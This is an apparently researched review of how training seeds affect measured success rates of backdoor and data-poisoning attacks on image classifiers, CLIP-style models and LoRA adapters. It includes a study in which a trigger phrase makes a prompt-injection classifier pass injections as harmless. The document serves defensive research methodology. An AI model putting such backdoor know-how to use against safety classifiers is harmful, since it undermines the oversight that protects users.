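# Random seeds and the measurement of backdoor and poisoning attacks on neural networks

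## Poisoning experiments, training seeds and attack success rates

Data poisoning means changing part of a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. Neural networks are vulnerable to it because they learn their behaviour from examples. Training adjusts a network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its outputs, until the outputs fit the data, and nobody writes or reads the resulting rules. The data often come from the web, and Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) point out in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that it is often infeasible to properly vet datasets with millions of scraped items.

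Researchers study the threat by tampering with a dataset, training a network on it and counting how often the intended misbehaviour appears. The count depends on the tampering but also on chance, because training uses random numbers. The same experiment can produce a very different count with another random seed. Anyone who compares two attacks or two defences has to separate the effects of the tampering from those of chance.

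### Attacks with and without a trigger

A backdoor is behaviour learned in training that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), the first backdoor poisoning attack was BadNets, which Gu and colleagues proposed in 2017. They put a small patch on some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they chose. Suppose the patch is a yellow square and the class is "bird". The trained classifier labels a picture of a lorry correctly, but if someone adds a yellow square to the picture, it labels it "bird".

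Triggerless targeted poisoning needs no signal in the input. The attacker picks one input in advance, such as a photograph of a dog, and alters the training data so that the trained network classifies that photograph as a cat but still classifies other dogs correctly. NIST distinguishes this attack and backdoor poisoning from availability poisoning, which degrades a model on all inputs and therefore shows up in ordinary accuracy figures.

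Triggerless attacks usually aim at one image, although Schwarzschild and colleagues remark that they could also aim at a whole collection. A network with a single-target attack therefore yields only one result, a hit or a miss, whereas a tester can try a backdoored network on thousands of images with the trigger added.

### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs on which one trained model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

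Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured both clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Lelle poisoned adapters, which are small add-on modules that fit a language model to a specific task. The task was to sort user prompts into harmless ones and prompt injections, which are texts that try to hijack a language model with their own instructions. A short trigger phrase was meant to make the classifier label an injection as harmless. The test set held 116 prompts, 60 of them injections. To measure clean accuracy, Lelle ran all 116 without the trigger and counted the correct answers. To measure ASR, Lelle put the trigger in front of the 60 injections and counted how many were classified as harmless.

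Neither figure means much alone. An adapter that called every prompt harmless would have an ASR of 100%, but its clean accuracy of 56 out of 116, or 48%, would show that it was simply a broken classifier. Small scoring choices also affect the ASR. Lelle counted an unreadable answer as a missed injection, and so as a success for the attacker. With 60 inputs, the ASR can only change in steps of 1.7 percentage points, and one adapter trained without poisoned examples scored 1.7% because it missed one injection. Both figures describe a single set of weights, normally the checkpoint (saved copy) from the end of training.

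### What a training seed controls

Training software makes its random choices using a random number generator, and the training seed is the number that fixes the generator's output. A run is one complete training of one model under one seed. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, cover the usual sources of randomness: the initial weights, the order of the data, augmentation (such as random flips and crops of training images) and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. In a poisoning experiment, the seed may also determine which examples are poisoned. Because it sets the order of the data, ten poisoned examples can appear close together or far apart during training.

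Authors often use one seed for several of these choices. Lelle's seed set the selection of poisoned examples, the adapter's initial weights and the shuffling, which is convenient but makes it unclear which of them caused a difference between two runs. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) used separate seeds for initial weights and data order, tried every combination and found that the two had effects of similar size. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time, with 200 seeds for each, on five ordinary learning tasks. Resampling the training data changed the scores most. Initial weights generally accounted for less than half as much variance, about the same as data order. If poisoned data behave similarly, an experimenter who keeps the same poisoned examples in every run and varies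 only the initial weights will underestimate how much the results vary.

Training twice with every seed fixed can still produce different networks. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, because the 1 is lost to rounding, but it gives 1 if the subtraction comes first. Graphics processors add up many numbers in parallel and may combine the partial sums in a different order each time. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) names two further causes, which are software that picks the fastest algorithm at run time and atomic operations, in which parallel processes update the same memory cell in whatever order they finish. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that non-deterministic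 operations of this kind yielded 1,000 trained models that a single user on a single machine could not reproduce.

The rounding differences are tiny. Summers and Dinneen measured one of 0.003% in a single operation of cuDNN, a widely used low-level library. Experimenters cannot control this noise with a seed. They can only switch it off, which reduces speed by about 15%. When Summers and Dinneen trained 100 image classifiers, varying only this noise, accuracy spread as widely as it did across 100 different sets of initial weights. The source of a disturbance matters little, because training amplifies any small change. To test this, they changed one weight by the smallest amount that the number format allows. After three passes through the data, the changed and unchanged networks differed in accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. By the end of training their accuracies had almost converged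 again (90.0% and 90.1%), but across many such runs the one-bit change produced about as much variation as all the other sources together.

### One run per condition

A confound is a factor that changes along with the factor under study and could produce the observed difference by itself. For example, a researcher might train one network with 50 poisoned examples and another with 100, and measure ASRs of 30% and 90%. The networks differ in poison count (the absolute number of poisoned examples), but also in the random events of their training. Either or both could have caused the 60-point difference, and no statistical test on these two numbers can separate their effects. Using more test inputs would only measure the ASRs of the same two networks more precisely.

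Using the same seed for both networks is a weak remedy, because 50 extra examples change the shuffled order and the contents of the batches, and training amplifies the change. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a competition entry from outside the poisoning literature, shows how a shared seed can mislead. It reports training on four nested datasets of 2,000 to 3,000 examples, always with seed 42. The error score fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the data grew, an apparent benefit of more data. When every size was repeated with three fresh seeds, the average error was between 0.040 and 0.041 at all four sizes.

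Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, compared ten backdoor attacks on image classifiers and trained each configuration once in their main experiments. They tested one of the attacks, Adap-Patch, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 92.2% when they poisoned 0.3% of the training data, but only 30.1% when they poisoned 5%. Fourteen further runs at the lower poisoning rate all ended at 71.5% or above, so the high figure was not a fluke. They report no such reruns at the higher poisoning rate, so the poisoning rate, the seed or both could have contributed to the low figure.

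How much the seed affects the ASR depends on the attack. Tajalli and colleagues trained four attacks on CIFAR-10 under five seeds each. For three of them, the ASR varied by less than half a percentage point. For the fourth, WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the image, it ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. Readers can't tell where in that range a single WaNet result fell, and results from the other three attacks would give them no reason to suspect such a wide range.

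### Two quantities that share a name

A "success rate" reported over several runs may be the mean attack success rate (ASR), averaged over the trained networks. Or it may be the run success probability, which is the probability that a new run produces a network whose ASR reaches a stated threshold.

Two attacks can have the same mean ASR but very different run success probabilities. Suppose one attack reaches an ASR of 100% in half of all runs and 0% in the other half, while a second reaches 50% in every run. Both have a mean ASR of 50%, but with a threshold of 80%, the run success probability is one half for the first attack and zero for the second. This difference matters to an attacker who has only one chance to poison a model.

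The share of runs that count as successful depends on the ASR threshold, so the two have to be reported together. Of the 15 Adap-Patch runs at the lower poisoning rate, which covered three target classes, 13 (87%) reached an ASR of at least 80%, and all 15 reached at least 70%.

A triggerless attack on a single image either succeeds or fails in each run, so its average success rate is the same as the share of successful runs. Schwarzschild and colleagues report such rates from 100 trials. For each trial, they randomly chose one of ten saved networks, a target image and the images to poison, so their rates average over differences between targets as well as networks.

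### Why more test inputs cannot replace more runs

A mean attack success rate (ASR) is uncertain for two reasons. ASR varies among models trained in the same way with different seeds (between-run variation), and each model's ASR is estimated from a limited number of test inputs (within-run sampling error).

To combine them one needs the variance, which is the average squared distance of a set of values from their mean. Its square root is the standard deviation, roughly the distance from the mean at which a typical value lies. Suppose a researcher trains R runs and tests each on m inputs. A run's measured ASR is its true ASR plus a testing error. Averaging over m inputs divides the variance of that error by m. Whatever a run's true ASR is, its testing error is zero on average, so the error is uncorrelated with the true ASR and the two variances add up. Averaging over R independent runs then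 divides the sum by R:

variance of the mean ASR = (between-run variance) / R + (within-run variance) / (R × m)

The within-run variance is the variance of a single test's outcome. If each test either succeeds or fails, this variance is the average of p(1 − p) over the models, where p is a model's true ASR, and is at most 0.25. This decomposition is called the law of total variance. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) applies it to repeated training runs to find out how far a one-seed report can be from the average.

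The standard error is the square root of the variance of the mean. It measures how far the reported mean would typically fall from the true mean across repetitions of the whole experiment. For example, a hypothetical attack might have a mean ASR of 60%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between runs. The between-run variance is then 0.20² = 0.04, and the within-run variance is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.04 = 0.20.

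| Runs (R) | Inputs per run (m) | Between-run term | Within-run term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0400 | 0.0020 | 20.5 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.0400 | 0.00002 | 20.0 points |
| 3 | 100 | 0.0133 | 0.0007 | 11.8 points |
| 3 | 10,000 | 0.0133 | 0.000007 | 11.5 points |
| 30 | 10 | 0.0013 | 0.0007 | 4.5 points |
| 30 | 100 | 0.0013 | 0.00007 | 3.7 points |

Using a hundred times as many test inputs reduces the standard error of the one-run experiment by only half a point. The between-run term does not depend on m, so more testing cannot shrink it. Thirty runs with ten inputs each use the same 300 tests as three runs with a hundred each, but their standard error is less than half as large. They also require 27 more trainings, so planning the number of runs needs a separate calculation.

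A common mistake is to pool the answers from all runs. Treating the 300 hits and misses from three runs as 300 independent observations gives a standard error of √(0.24/300), or 2.8 points, when the correct figure is 11.8. Answers from the same network aren't independent, because they all depend on how that network's training turned out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the same error for benchmarks whose questions come in related groups. On two popular tests, accounting for the grouping could more than triple the standard error. In biology, measuring one mouse repeatedly is called technical replication, and *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data* warns against confusing it with sample size. The same distinction applies to repeated tests of one trained network in a poisoning experiment.

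### How large the between-run part is in practice

Results from other kinds of training suggest that scores often vary more between training runs than between repeated evaluations of the same model. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), models trained with the same method but three different seeds scored 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on a set of mathematics problems, while repeated tests of one fixed model typically differed by about 0.006. *The FID Lottery* (2026) trained an image generator with 25 seeds and found that retraining changed its quality score 3.2 times as much as drawing new sample images from the same model.

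*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) is a serious counterexample. Jordan trained the same CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times to test whether the lucky runs were really better. Because the spread in test accuracy includes sampling error, Jordan computed the variance that would arise if errors on different test images were independent, each with a probability equal to the share of runs that got that image wrong. Subtracting this from the observed variance, with a small correction for the size of the test set, reduced the standard deviation from 0.149 to 0.033 percentage points. All the seeds were therefore nearly equally accurate on new images from the same source.

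So one run may be enough to measure clean accuracy in a standard, fully trained image classifier. Jordan found more variation in other settings. Fine-tuning the language model BERT-large left a genuine standard deviation of 2.08 points between runs, against 0.21 for the smaller BERT-base, and ImageNet classifiers varied several times more on unfamiliar kinds of test images, such as sketches, than on familiar ones. Inputs with a trigger are also unlike ordinary test data, and the network learns about them from a small share of its examples, so by analogy, attack success rates may also vary more between runs. The WaNet runs support this, since the five seeds were 36 points apart, while sampling error with about 10,000 test images is at most half a point.

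Experimenters usually test every run on the same inputs, some of which may be easy or hard for every network, and the two-level formula does not account for this. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents that navigate game maps, handles the problem with separate variances for the seed, the map, the combination of the two and the noise of repeated evaluation. Lelle's 60 injections correspond to the maps. The two-level formula is enough for claims about those 60 prompts, but a claim about injections in general carries extra uncertainty that shrinks only with more prompts, however many adapters one trains.

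### Reading an error bar

A confidence interval is a range calculated from the standard error. If the experiment were repeated many times, 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the true value. The interval extends about two standard errors either side of the mean when there are many runs, and further when there are few, because the standard deviation is then only a rough estimate. If three runs give ASRs of 40%, 60% and 80%, the standard deviation is 20 points and the standard error is 20/√3, or 11.5 points. The multiplier for three runs is 4.3, so the interval stretches from 10% to beyond 100%. This calculation covers both terms of the formula because each measured ASR already includes its own testing error.

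Published tables often print a "±" that could stand for any of these. *Dark Distillation* (2025), a backdoor study with ten seeds, reports the standard deviation, which measures how much single runs differ and does not shrink as runs are added. Schwarzschild and colleagues report 92.00 ± 2.71 for one attack, where 2.71 is the standard error of 100 attempts that each succeed or fail, √(0.92 × 0.08/100). *Projected Distillation* uses the sign in some tables for the standard error over three training seeds and in others for repeated tests of a single model. Even if repeated tests of one model give a narrow error bar, the next training run could give a result 40 points away.

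## Image classifiers: attacks retested with one hundred trials each

By 2020 researchers had published several attacks that could make an image classifier mislabel a picture chosen by the attacker, and mostly reported high success rates. Schwarzschild and colleagues wanted to compare these attacks but could not do so from the published figures, because each paper used its own network design, training method and limit on how far the attacker could alter an image, and some ran very few trials. They therefore rebuilt four attacks and ran each one a hundred times. They circulated the work in 2020 and published it in 2021 at ICML, a large machine learning conference.

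All four attacks are clean-label, meaning that the attacker slightly changes the pixels of some training images but leaves their labels correct, so that a person checking the data should notice nothing. Feature Collision (2018) and Convex Polytope (2019) are triggerless and aim at one target image. Clean-Label Backdoor (2018) and Hidden Trigger Backdoor (2019) use a small patch as the trigger. The images the attacker alters, called base images, often come from the class that the attacker wants the network to assign to the target.

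### Thirty, fifty or ten trials

The original Feature Collision experiments had 30 trials each and the Convex Polytope experiments had 50, always on the same pretrained networks. Running more trials on the same networks measures an attack's success on them more precisely, but doesn't show how well it would work on others. Both papers also used mostly one pair of classes, with Feature Collision altering frogs to attack an aeroplane and Convex Polytope altering ships to attack a frog. The Hidden Trigger Backdoor experiments used random class pairs, but only ten trials on CIFAR-10.

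Ten trials give only a rough estimate of an attack's success rate when each trial is either a hit or a miss. Suppose the true rate is 69%, the figure that Schwarzschild and colleagues later measured for Hidden Trigger Backdoor. The standard error with ten trials is √(0.69 × 0.31/10), or 14.6 percentage points, compared with 4.6 points with a hundred. About three in ten experiments with ten trials would give a rate of 50% or less, or of 90% or more, by chance. If this attack were compared with one whose true rate is 86%, using ten trials of each, the expected gap would be 17 points with a standard error of 18.

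The fixed class pairs mattered less than one might expect. Feature Collision succeeded in 80% of trials on its original pair and 92% on random pairs, while Convex Polytope succeeded in 83% and 88%. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that success depends heavily on the pair, but the Convex Polytope difference is only one standard error, and both attacks' original pairs were, if anything, harder than random ones.

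### The attacks under their original conditions

Each trial used one of the ten saved networks, with a random target, base class and set of base images. Schwarzschild and colleagues made the poisoned images, trained a network on them and checked how it labelled the target, with the patch added if the attack was a backdoor. For Clean-Label Backdoor alone, they trained the victim (the network under attack) from scratch.

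In settings close to the original ones, the attacks worked. The success rates, with standard errors, were 92.00 ± 2.71% for Feature Collision, 88.00 ± 3.25% for Convex Polytope, 86.00 ± 3.47% for Clean-Label Backdoor and 69.00 ± 4.62% for Hidden Trigger Backdoor. Hidden Trigger Backdoor clearly did worse than the others, but even a hundred trials per attack are too few to rank the top three. The four-point difference between Feature Collision and Convex Polytope, for example, is smaller than its standard error.

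### Changing one condition at a time

Next they changed one feature of each set-up and repeated the hundred trials. The table gives success rates in per cent and repeats the baseline figure where the original set-up already had the feature.

| Set-up | Feature Collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-Label Backdoor | Hidden Trigger Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
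| SGD, normalization and augmentation | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Smaller changes to the images | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Pretraining on a different dataset | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
| Victim of another design than the attacker's | 4 | 16 | 86 | 2 |

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is a common optimizer, the rule for updating a network's weights during training. ResNet-18 is a widely used network design, whereas three of the four attacks were first tested on designs that few people would deploy.

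The drops from 92% to 4% and from 86% to 1% are each more than ten standard errors, so an unlucky draw of networks or targets can't explain them. Three of the smaller drops, from 88% to 80%, from 86% to 80% and from 69% to 59%, could be chance, because each is about one and a half standard errors or less.

The optimizer's share of the blame is less certain than the text of the paper suggests. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that networks trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison. With normalization and augmentation in place, Convex Polytope did fall from 37% under Adam, the optimizer in the original experiments, to 12% under SGD. Feature Collision went the other way, from 42% to 51%, a difference well within chance. Most of its loss had therefore occurred before the optimizer changed. (For Convex Polytope under SGD the main text gives 19.09%, which can't come from exactly 100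 trials, since these produce whole percentages.)

Success rates also depended heavily on the trigger. Hidden Trigger Backdoor's success rate dropped to 20% when its patch shrank from 8 × 8 to 3 × 3 pixels. Clean-Label Backdoor's dropped from 86% to 2% when it used Hidden Trigger Backdoor's patch, resized to fit.

The size of the training set affected how often attacks succeeded, even at a constant poisoning rate. Schwarzschild and colleagues poisoned 1% of the data in each test, from 5 images out of 500 to 500 out of 50,000. As the training set grew, the success rate of Convex Polytope fell from 100% to 26%, while that of Clean-Label Backdoor rose from 6% to 92%. Clean-Label Backdoor improved abruptly, from success in 4% of trials with 200 poisoned images to 30% with 300, 68% with 400 and 92% with 500. These counts fall in a transition zone, a range in which an attack works in some runs or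 on some inputs but not reliably. The attack would look harmless if tested only with 200 poisoned images and dependable if tested only with 500, although the poisoning rate is the same.

### Training from scratch

In their benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested all attacks under the same rules. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could make small changes to 500 of the 50,000 training images, and the victim network started from random weights. The benchmark also included two newer attacks, Bullseye Polytope and the one introduced in *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020). A seed fixed the choice of targets and base images, so every attack was tested on the same hundred cases and no attack could score higher because it drew easier ones.

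Witches' Brew succeeded in 26% of trials. The other five attacks stayed below 3%, including Clean-Label Backdoor, which had reached 86% in a test that also poisoned 500 images and trained the victim from scratch. The 26% is an average over three network designs, with success rates of 45% for ResNet-18, 25% for MobileNetV2 and 8% for VGG11. Its standard error of 4.38 points is calculated from 100 trials, although there were 300 networks. This caution is sensible because the three designs were tested on the same targets, and a target that is easy to attack in one design may be easy in the others.

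A second benchmark used TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and ran only 25 trials per attack because of the computation required. Bullseye Polytope, which had succeeded in 2% of trials on CIFAR-10, reached 44.0 ± 9.9%, compared with 32.0 ± 9.3% for Witches' Brew. If the two sets of trials are independent, the 12-point difference has a standard error of almost 14 points, so this comparison does not establish which attack is stronger. Several other attacks never succeeded in 25 trials. The usual formula would give these a standard error of zero, so Schwarzschild and colleagues used the largest possible value, 10 points, whenever an attack had fewer than five successes or failures.

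### Why these trials do not isolate the seed

The retest is good evidence that published success rates depended on particular training conditions, and its hundred trials per attack give much more reliable averages than ten or thirty would. It does not measure how much the training seed matters, because the large drops in success rate followed deliberate changes to augmentation, architecture, the size of the image perturbations and, for at least one attack, the optimizer.

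The trials varied the target along with the network, so a success rate of 69% could mean that the attack always works on 69% of targets and never on the rest, or that it works on every target in 69% of runs. The hundred results would look the same either way, but the difference matters to an attacker who cares about one particular photograph.

The published standard errors for the tests that reused ten checkpoints are also a problem, because they treat the hundred trials as independent although about ten of them share each checkpoint. For example, if the true success rates of different checkpoints had a standard deviation of 10 points around 69%, ten checkpoints with ten trials each would give a standard error of about 5.5 points instead of 4.6. The published rates are totals over all ten checkpoints, so readers can't tell how large this effect was.

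### Eight networks for each poisoned dataset

To separate the effect of the network from that of the target, researchers have to train several networks on the same poisoned data. Geiping and colleagues did this when they tested Witches' Brew. They observed that some targets are easier to poison than others, and that the same poisoned dataset may work in some runs and fail in others.

They usually drew ten settings at random, each consisting of a target class, a poison class, a target image and the training images to alter. For each setting they made one poisoned dataset. On CIFAR-10 they then trained eight newly initialized networks on each dataset, so a typical result comes from 80 training runs. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training images, they trained only one network per setting, so the effect of the target again can't be separated from the effect of the training run.

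A run counted as a success only if the network gave the target the label the attacker wanted; another wrong label did not count. Geiping and colleagues averaged the eight outcomes in each setting and calculated the standard error from the ten averages instead of pooling all 80 results. In one experiment, where the victim used augmentation but the attack did not account for it, the success rate was 32.50 ± 12.27%. Pooling would have given a standard error of only 5.2 points.

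A standard error of 12.27 points over ten settings implies a standard deviation of about 39 points between them. If all ten had been equally hard, random variation across eight training runs per setting would have produced a standard deviation of about 17 points (√(0.325 × 0.675/8)), so the settings must have differed a great deal in difficulty. The target image may not be the only cause, because each setting also had its own class pair and its own poisoned images, which Geiping and colleagues generated only once.

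They reused the same seeds for every method and threat model, so that competing attacks were tested on the same targets (the section on how many runs an attack needs explains the general case for such pairing). On ResNet-18, Witches' Brew reached 90.00 ± 3.87%, while MetaPoison, an earlier and much slower attack, reached 42.50 ± 8.33%. They also used one group of seeds to tune the attack on CIFAR-10 and another for the final evaluation. Otherwise they might have picked options that happened to suit the ten test targets. They recommend that future work use new targets, and more of them if computing power allows.

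Ten settings are still few, so the estimate of the standard error is itself rough. Three of their tables appear to report the same configuration, with success rates of 91.25%, 90% and 90% but standard errors of 6.1, 3.9 and 4.7 points. On the benchmark's hundred cases, they measured an average success rate of 29.67% for the basic version of their attack, while Schwarzschild and colleagues found 26%. The whole difference comes from MobileNetV2, where they measured 36% and Schwarzschild and colleagues measured 25%. The rates for the other two designs are identical. Chance could produce a gap of that size, but so could a difference in how the two groups trained the network.

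One small experiment held the target and the poisoned data constant. Geiping and colleagues uploaded a single poisoned version of ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a classifier on a customer's data without revealing how, and used it to train five classifiers. All five had 69% accuracy on ordinary images and ranked the attacker's label among their top five guesses for the target. Only one made it the top guess, so by the usual criterion the attack succeeded once and failed four times.

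### Easy and hard targets

In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the targets of attacks, using the first 100 aeroplane pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set. They used the Witches' Brew method to push every picture towards each of the nine wrong labels. They tried each of these 900 attacks on eight networks with different initial weights.

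The average success rate was 78.94%, but few attacks had a rate close to that. All eight networks gave the attacker's label in 58.67% of attacks, and three or fewer did in 17.44%. If every attack had the same 78.94% chance in each run, about 15% would have succeeded all eight times and only about 1% three times or fewer. Differences between targets and labels must therefore account for much of the spread. In the remaining 24% of attacks, between four and seven networks gave the attacker's label, so the result also depended on the initialization.

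Xu and colleagues could partly predict, without running an attack, how hard each test image would be to poison. They trained 100 clean networks for 40 epochs (passes through the data) and recorded how often the networks labelled each test image correctly across all epochs. They then ran 72,000 attacks on two groups of images from each class, the 50 labelled correctly most often and the 50 labelled correctly least often. Images that the networks had labelled correctly nearly all the time were harder to poison. Among aeroplanes, the attack succeeded in 47.28% of runs on the first group and 93.83% on the second.

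A target's training history was a better guide to the attack's success than the finished network. In one comparison, a group of hard targets and a group of easier ones both had a final confidence above 99.8% in the correct label, yet the attack succeeded in 47% of runs on the hard group and 91% on the easier one. The difference remained with more poison. Poisoning 5% of the data gave a 73% success rate on ten very consistent images, only slightly above the 70% reached on ten inconsistent ones with 0.1% poisoned.

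These extremes make consistency look like a better predictor of success than it is for ordinary targets. Across 200 randomly chosen aeroplane images, the correlation between consistency and success was only −0.144 for Witches' Brew, but −0.511 for Bullseye Polytope. On TinyImageNet the pattern did not hold, and the least consistent images were often the hardest to poison. Some targets were easy because the clean network already gave them the wrong label, as it did in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and wrong label. Xu and colleagues removed these combinations when they compared labels, but they do not mention removing them when they compared consistent and inconsistent images.

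Target difficulty is therefore a source of variation separate from the seed. Like the choice of Lelle's 60 injections, it does not average out with more runs.

### Small models that were sometimes poisoned

Differences between runs can also depend on the size of the network. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) studied models that learn from pictures and their captions, the best known of which is OpenAI's CLIP. Contrastive learning trains one network for images and another for text. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training makes the embeddings of a picture and its caption similar.

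Training one such model took them about 100 GPU hours. To estimate a backdoor's success rate, they trained 32 models at each of three poisoning rates, which took nearly 10,000 GPU hours. For later experiments, they trained only eight models per condition and replaced the success rate with a less noisy measure, the backdoor z-score. This score measures how much more similar the embeddings of images with the trigger are to each other than those of ordinary images are. A score near zero means the trigger has hardly any effect.

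They then varied the size of the model. At 1 million parameters (adjustable weights), the model never learned the backdoor. At about 30 million it always did, with scores between 5.1 and 5.9. At 5 million the result varied between training runs, with a score of 5.4 in some and 0.3 in others.

Carlini and Terzis chose the z-score for its low variance, so noisy testing is unlikely to explain the split, although a z-score of 5.4 does not translate directly into an attack success rate. A researcher who trained only one 5-million-parameter model could have concluded either that such models resist the backdoor or that they are as vulnerable as models six times larger.

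### A single seed in 2026

Not every recent study repeats its trials. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared two kinds of poisoning on small greyscale pictures of digits and clothes. They ran each condition once, using the same fixed seed throughout. Their classifiers were logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest, none of which is a neural network. The two linear methods don't depend on random initial weights as a deep network does, but the seed still affects which 8,000 images they are trained on and which of those are poisoned.

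Whether using a single fixed seed matters depends on the claim. Khan and Abusaqer's backdoor, a white square in the corner of the image, had an attack success rate of at least 96.67% in all 18 conditions, and a different seed is unlikely to turn that into a failure. Their finer comparisons are weaker. In a separate test they gave some training images random wrong labels, and the random forest's accuracy on clothes was 83.85% with 5% wrong labels, 83.95% with 10% and 84.35% with 20%. The rise is ten images out of 2,000, less than the sampling error of one accuracy figure, so it is weak evidence that more wrong labels improved the classifier. Khan and Abusaqer fixed the seed to make the work reproducible, but anyone who repeats it with the same seed should get much the same numbers, including whatever part of them is due to chance.

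## Language-model adapters: one seed compared with three

In a preprint of May 2026, Lelle first used a single seed, as Khan and Abusaqer did, and then repeated part of the experiment with three. The two sets of results look very different. The task was the prompt classification described in the first section, in which a trigger phrase is meant to make the classifier label an injection as harmless. Most of the adapters were for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, an open language model with 1.5 billion weights.

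### How LoRA works and where the seed enters

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a specific task. Full fine-tuning changes the model's weight matrices. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes fewer computing resources because it leaves each matrix W unchanged and trains only two thin matrices, B and A. The model then computes with W + BA. If W has 1,536 rows and 1,536 columns, it holds about 2.36 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so they hold 49,152 numbers in total, about 2% as many. Lelle attached such a pair to each of 196 matrices. Because LoRA adapters are small, people share hundreds of thousands of them on public sites such as Hugging Face, and a user who downloads one usually can't check what data it was trained on.

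*Learning Rate Matters* (2026) explains that B starts at zero and A at random values. Their product is therefore zero, so a model with a new adapter behaves exactly like the base model, whatever the seed. The seed affects training from the first step, however, because B receives an input x only as Ax, and A's random values determine which mixtures of the input's features B can respond to.

### From a sharp threshold to a gradual rise

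Lelle first trained one adapter at each of six poison counts, adding the poisoned examples to 546 ordinary ones. With 0, 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples, the ASR was at most 1.7% (one of the 60 test injections), no higher than for the adapter without poison. With 25 and 50, it was 100%. Lelle recognised that single runs at such widely spaced counts can't distinguish a sharp threshold from a gradual rise with a lot of variation between seeds.

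Lelle therefore trained 30 more adapters, using seeds 1, 2 and 42 at every count from 15 to 24. The table gives the results in per cent. The last two columns, a corrected standard deviation and the half-width of a 95% confidence interval, were calculated for this report from Lelle's printed figures.

| Poison count | Mean ASR | Standard deviation, as printed | Mean clean accuracy | Corrected standard deviation | 95% interval |
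|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.1 | 8.6 | 94.5 | 10.5 | ± 26 |
| 16 | 30.6 | 6.8 | 96.6 | 8.3 | ± 21 |
| 17 | 39.4 | 7.9 | 95.1 | 9.7 | ± 24 |
| 18 | 45.6 | 13.9 | 95.7 | 17.0 | ± 42 |
| 19 | 56.1 | 5.5 | 95.4 | 6.7 | ± 17 |
| 20 | 72.8 | 17.1 | 96.3 | 20.9 | ± 52 |
| 21 | 78.9 | 15.5 | 95.1 | 19.0 | ± 47 |
| 22 | 68.9 | 21.7 | 96.8 | 26.6 | ± 66 |
| 23 | 91.7 | 2.4 | 95.7 | 2.9 | ± 7 |
| 24 | 93.9 | 6.4 | 95.7 | 7.8 | ± 19 |

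The rise from 31% to 94% is real, since the difference is about eight times its standard error, but it is gradual. It looked like a threshold partly because of the seed and partly because nobody had measured the middle of the curve. Nobody has measured counts from 11 to 14 either, so it remains unclear where the transition zone begins.

At 19 poisoned examples, all three adapters had an ASR fairly close to 56%. The backdoor worked on roughly half of the injections in every run, rather than on all of them in half of the runs and none in the rest (a later section discusses attacks that do split this way). Clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% throughout, so it could not be used to tell how well the backdoor worked.

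### Which standard deviation Lelle used

The population formula for the standard deviation divides the sum of squared distances from the mean by the number of values, and suits a complete set. The sample formula divides by one less, and suits a few runs treated as a sample of all possible runs. For three runs, the sample formula gives a result 22% larger, and it is the correct one for confidence intervals.

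Lelle does not state which standard deviation formula the table uses, but the row for 23 examples shows that it is the population formula. A mean of 91.7% over 60 injections implies that the three adapters let through 55 injections on average. Whole numbers with that average, such as 56, 56 and 53, can give a population standard deviation of 2.4 points. No such set gives 2.4 with the sample formula, where the nearest possible values are 1.7 and 2.9. A later experiment with another trigger phrase confirms this. Its three ASRs were 81.7%, 90.0% and 66.7%, and the printed standard deviation of 9.7 points matches the population formula, while the sample formula gives 11.8.

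### Three runs at a count of 22

The mean ASR with 22 poisoned examples was 68.9%. Using the printed standard deviation of 21.7 points, the 95% interval is ± 4.3 × 21.7/√3, or ± 54 points. With the corrected 26.6 points, it is ± 66 points, from 3% to well beyond 100%. Because the interval includes impossible values, the bell-shaped distribution assumed in the calculation seems to fit badly here. Three runs are too few to show the true distribution, so it is safest to treat them as very weak evidence about the mean.

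Nearly all of the spread in measured ASR came from differences between the adapters, rather than from testing each one on only 60 injections. Sampling error adds at most 0.689 × 0.311/60, or 0.0036, to the variance of a measured ASR. The observed variance is 0.266², or 0.071, so sampling error explains about 5% of it. With the printed standard deviation, the share would be 8%.

The mean fell from 78.9% with 21 poisoned examples to 68.9% with 22. This ten-point difference has a standard error of about 19 points, so it is no evidence that the extra example weakened the attack.

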